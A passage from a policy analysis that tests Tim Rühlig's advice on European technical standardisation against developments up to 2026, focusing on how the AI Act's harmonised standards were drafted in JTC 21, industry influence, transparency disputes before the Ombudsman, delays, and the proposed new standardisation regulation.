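The forum got its renewal, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *The High-Level Forum on Standardization held its fourth meeting* (2026), its members met in March 2026 to review the first mandate and plan seven areas of work for the second. Four full meetings in just over three years is not many for a body that was supposed to coordinate European positions abroad. The forum's reports show that people are talking to each other, as Rühlig wanted, but not that it has changed the outcome of a vote in ISO or the IEC.

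*The tech standards that shape the future*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, is more critical. It describes the forum as focused mainly on the EU and lacking both civil society and foreign policy expertise. The complaint about civil society goes too far, since the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation's *Recommendations on national inclusiveness* (2024) lists the consumer group ANEC, the environmental group ECOS and the trade union confederation ETUC among the contributors. The complaint about foreign policy matters more for Rühlig's purposes, because he had hoped the forum would connect political goals with the engineers' experience.

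ECFR proposes a permanent monitoring platform that closely resembles Rühlig's standards tracker, but its proposal is more concrete. Software would collect public data on new projects and leadership changes in standards bodies, and experts from industry, civil society and government would interpret it. The platform would concentrate on technologies the EU considers critical. ECFR still saw a need for such a platform, which suggests that Rühlig's advice on knowledge had had little effect.

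Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues (2025) judge the Strategy as a whole more harshly. In *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?*, a Clingendael report funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, they write that the Strategy "still lacks key implementation steps" and call Europe's approach fragmented, under-resourced and slow. Rühlig had given the same warning about resources the day after the Strategy appeared.

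The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that the law had been moderately effective in shortening the work on harmonised standards, but that they still took six years on average, three of them for drafting and reaching consensus. That average also counts against Jonsson's advice to keep going. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), much as he did, that separating lawmaking from standard-setting has let standards keep pace with innovation. That is hard to maintain for digital products when standards take six years on average.

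Rühlig's advice has since moved towards trade and economic pressure. In January 2025 he and Joris Teer, writing for the EUISS, urged the EU to approach the new Trump administration with a plan for "economic security standards" before Washington acted without regard to European interests. The phrase seems to mean shared conditions for trade and technology, not technical standards of the kind CEN or ISO writes. His March 2026 paper with Alicia Garcia-Herrero concentrates on preserving and creating "technological chokepoints", according to Agence Europe's *EU has means to put pressure on Beijing, according to EUISS*. Europe can pursue both chokepoints and technical standards, but it would have to keep them apart, because a chokepoint gives power to whoever can deny access to it, while a standard becomes more valuable as more companies use it. Otherwise, other countries will suspect that Europe's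 standards are chokepoints too.

By July 2026, Rühlig was warning about Europe's industrial base. In *Europe’s Trade Power and the Race Against Deindustrialization*, Rühlig (2026) writes that Germany is losing about 10,000 industrial jobs a month, mainly for domestic reasons such as high energy prices and weak private investment, and that Chinese overcapacity is speeding up the decline. If European industries shrink, companies will probably pay for fewer engineers to sit on standards committees.

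## The AI Act's standards as a test of the advice, 2023 to 2026

Rühlig seems never to have assessed the AI Act's standards in print, and he mentions AI only in passing. Any comparison of those standards with his criteria therefore relies on his general advice. Other researchers have already used his work in writing about AI. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), cites his 2020 paper when it describes standards as a field of economic competition between major states.

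### The request and the committee

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces, courts or critical infrastructure. Providers must manage the risks of these systems and train them on suitable data, but the Act does not specify how much bias is too much or when a dataset is representative. Most providers will assess their own systems, so they will look to the standards to settle these questions.

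In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, M/593, on ten subjects. According to The European Files, these are risk management, data quality and governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, providers' quality management and conformity assessment. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with an amended version, M/613, which follows the final text of the Act.

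The Commission sent neither request to ETSI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the EU thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The same concern had arisen in the radio equipment case. Industry objected to Rühlig then that engineers judge proposals on technical grounds, and that objection would apply here too. By 2025 the concern was weaker, because ETSI had changed its voting rules and the Commission had included it in the request for the Cyber Resilience Act. But JTC 21 had been working on AI for almost four years, which was probably enough reason not to bring in another organisation.

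CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) names Denmark's national standards body as the committee's secretariat. Experts draft the texts in five working groups and speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations take the strategic decisions, and national bodies vote on the drafts. Four organisations that the EU recognises and funds, representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, can take part but cannot vote. They still have some influence, since one of them, Small Business Standards (SBS), leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

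According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards, mainly from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and writes its own to meet European needs and support EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. It could identify the editor of each of seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies.

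The most serious dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, American technology companies pushed hard to make it the standard for the Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 in SC 42 and was also editing the European text. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

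This decision only partly fits Rühlig's advice. It resembles his human rights criterion, and it settles what he had left open, since the Commission decided whether a text protected rights well enough and judged it against the law. But he also wanted the EU and the United States to cite the same international standards in their laws, and in this case the Commission could not do that without weakening the Act.

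### Who takes part

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 and civil society for 13. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four each. The only Chinese company was Huawei, also with four.

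The sample is incomplete and relies on what people write about themselves. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reports more than 200 registered experts. In July 2025, the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke of over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries, which may include people who work only in national committees.

Officials also acknowledged in that response that industry was in the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A later survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness seems to contradict them. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the survey shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Much of the difference may come from consultants. Without them, company employees are only 38%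 of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. But consultants can work for technology companies, and they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

The online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission therefore has no official figures on how many people from foreign companies are helping to write the AI standards, although it reportedly passed over ETSI because of such companies.

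In 2023, Rühlig took some reassurance from the rule that non-European companies can enter CEN and CENELEC committees only through national delegations. That safeguard looks weak for AI. A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, as Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

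Some companies also have influence inside the delegations. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of them, including Ireland's, and the February 2024 plenary took place in Microsoft's Dublin office. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but companies also have a strong influence on that position. Industry makes up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society makes up 4%. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each have several people on the committee.

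Rühlig expected stronger national bodies to reduce the influence of American and Asian technology giants. But in AI, the companies with the most subsidiaries can take part in many of these bodies at once, and several of them are American. The 2022 amendment does not address this, because it does not regulate who takes part in the national bodies.

### American companies and the Chinese state

Most of this evidence concerns American companies with a commercial aim. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say these companies want light standards, close to their existing internal policies and to international texts. European firms may often want the same. Rühlig, however, is most concerned about a state that can steer its companies' technical proposals towards political goals.

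Corporate Europe Observatory does not show that Huawei's representatives in JTC 21 acted on Beijing's instructions, and four people could not control a committee of this size alone. This does not rule out state guidance. Zhu, writing for the Finnish institute, calls China's approach to AI standards "enterprise-led and state-guided", and Rühlig describes the Chinese system as a whole in similar terms.

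Huawei has a stronger position internationally. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings in January 2025, a vice president of the company's research arm chaired SC 42, and Huawei employees were among the leaders of its working groups. Excluding Huawei from JTC 21 would not change its position in SC 42, whose texts are the starting point for many European drafts. Sending more Europeans to SC 42, as Rühlig's general advice implies, would do more to offset that position.

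JTC 21 treats China as a partner for dialogue. Hallensleben spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where, according to CEN-CENELEC, he stressed the need for EU-specific standards that still align with international ones. He recalled that his work on AI standards had begun in an IEC group on AI ethics that he co-led with a colleague from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI).

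He returned in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports discussions with CESI and with SAC/SC 42, the Chinese counterpart committee on AI, about regulation, testing and possible cooperation. The Finnish institute cites CESI's 2018 white paper as evidence that China wants to set the norms for AI. Rühlig favours such talks on condition that China reforms and complies with trade rules. CEN-CENELEC's announcement mentions no conditions, but it also mentions no joint drafting, so the risk in these meetings seems small.

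Seaman gives a reason to continue them in *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, a paper for the French institute Ifri. He finds the two sides at odds, with the EU writing standards around the risks its law addresses and China trying to combine control with innovation and competitiveness. Yet he thinks they need some common technical standards to cooperate on AI safety and avoid drifting further apart. Rühlig has a similar fear, that a China shut out of shared bodies would build its own.

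### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

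The Commission replied in February 2026 that those rules would not suit standard-setting. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same requirement in standard-setting would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its engineers. That is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but not against telling the public who the engineers work for. On disclosure, the Commission said that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that the effect on their business model would need assessment.

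CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex. Their rules keep working documents within the organisations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The inquiry led the Commission to shift its position somewhat. In January 2025 the Commission had written that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how CEN and CENELEC produced them. A year later, after the Ombudsman cited a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" and said that seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was still not satisfied about transparency. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness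 and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had required access to approved harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open. In 2021, Rühlig advised governments to insist on transparency in standard-setting abroad. That advice would be more persuasive if Europe disclosed who writes its own AI standards.

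### Late standards

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. JTC 21 then missed its August deadline.

In 2022, Rühlig had blamed such delays mainly on the HAS consultants, who check standards for the Commission. For AI, the Commission decided to do the checking itself, and a dozen officials took part in the February review. The standards were still late, mainly because the committee had not finished drafting them, a step that comes before the checking. His explanation may still hold for other sectors.

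In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

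Leaders of several of the AI standards projects protested within days. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they wrote that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, says the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where experts had found consensus hard to reach. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and said the enquiry remained open to everyone.

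This departed further from bottom-up standard-setting than anything the 2022 amendment required. It came from the standards organisations themselves, under pressure from the Commission, and had nothing to do with foreign influence. Rühlig prefers standards that industry and other interested groups write by consensus, and by that measure the deadline did more damage in this case than any security rule.

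The results so far are partial. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, shows that the quality management standard, EN 18286, had been published by July 2026. prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-1 on record keeping, transparency and human oversight were still in development. A published standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

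Under the Act as adopted, most rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. In November 2025, the European Commission therefore proposed amending the Act to link the start date to the availability of standards and other support (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). The proposal set final dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

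### Common specifications

The Commission could also adopt common specifications. Article 41 of the Act allows this if the Commission has requested harmonised standards and one of four conditions is met: no organisation accepted the request, the standards were late, they did not comply with the request, or they did too little to protect fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. JTC 21's missed deadline satisfies one of the four conditions, but the requirement on expected publication is harder to meet as long as the committee seems close to finishing.

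Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw wanted the Commission to take this route. They propose two tracks, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The European standardisation organisations would keep the work on interoperability and basic health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications, in a more open process, where a standard is politically contested or affects people whose interests conflict with the provider's. They place the high-risk AI standards in the second group.

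Rühlig's 2022 warning about a parallel, state-run system only partly conflicts with Yeung and Shaw's position. They worry about companies writing rules on rights, while he worries about a state taking over technical work that it cannot do well. Yeung and Shaw's case is strongest for questions that engineers have no special authority to answer, such as how much bias the law should tolerate, and weaker for test methods. They leave the procedure for further study, so it is not yet clear that the Commission's process would be more open than JTC 21's.

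In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plan to write common specifications for the Act and might fill the gap with guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. So far, the power to write common specifications has served as a threat but has not been used, and the parallel system Rühlig feared has not appeared in AI.

### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

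The Commission's proposal for a new standardisation law could change that. It was expected in the third quarter of 2026 and presented a few days late, on 6 October. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) explains that the proposal would repeal the existing regulation. Among the problems behind the revision, she lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

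The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years, the figure in its 2025 evaluation, to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

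An average of four years would have been too slow for the AI Act's standards. Four years from the May 2023 request would have been May 2027, after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The first standard took about three years, which is fast by the evaluation's measure, and still appeared barely before that date. For AI, the Commission would have to start earlier or give the standards more time before the rules apply.

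The proposal also revives the excellence hub, the institution that worried Rühlig most in 2022. Adach describes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, together with "requests through common specifications". This combination makes his warning more relevant than when he gave it. By contrast, the opening to other standards organisations would bring in more outside expertise. It could also give foreign companies another way into European standardisation, depending on the conditions those organisations have to meet.

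Small firms have already objected. Two days after the proposal, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carried a statement from the association SMEunited, which warned that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS published on 3 December with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomes the aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms.
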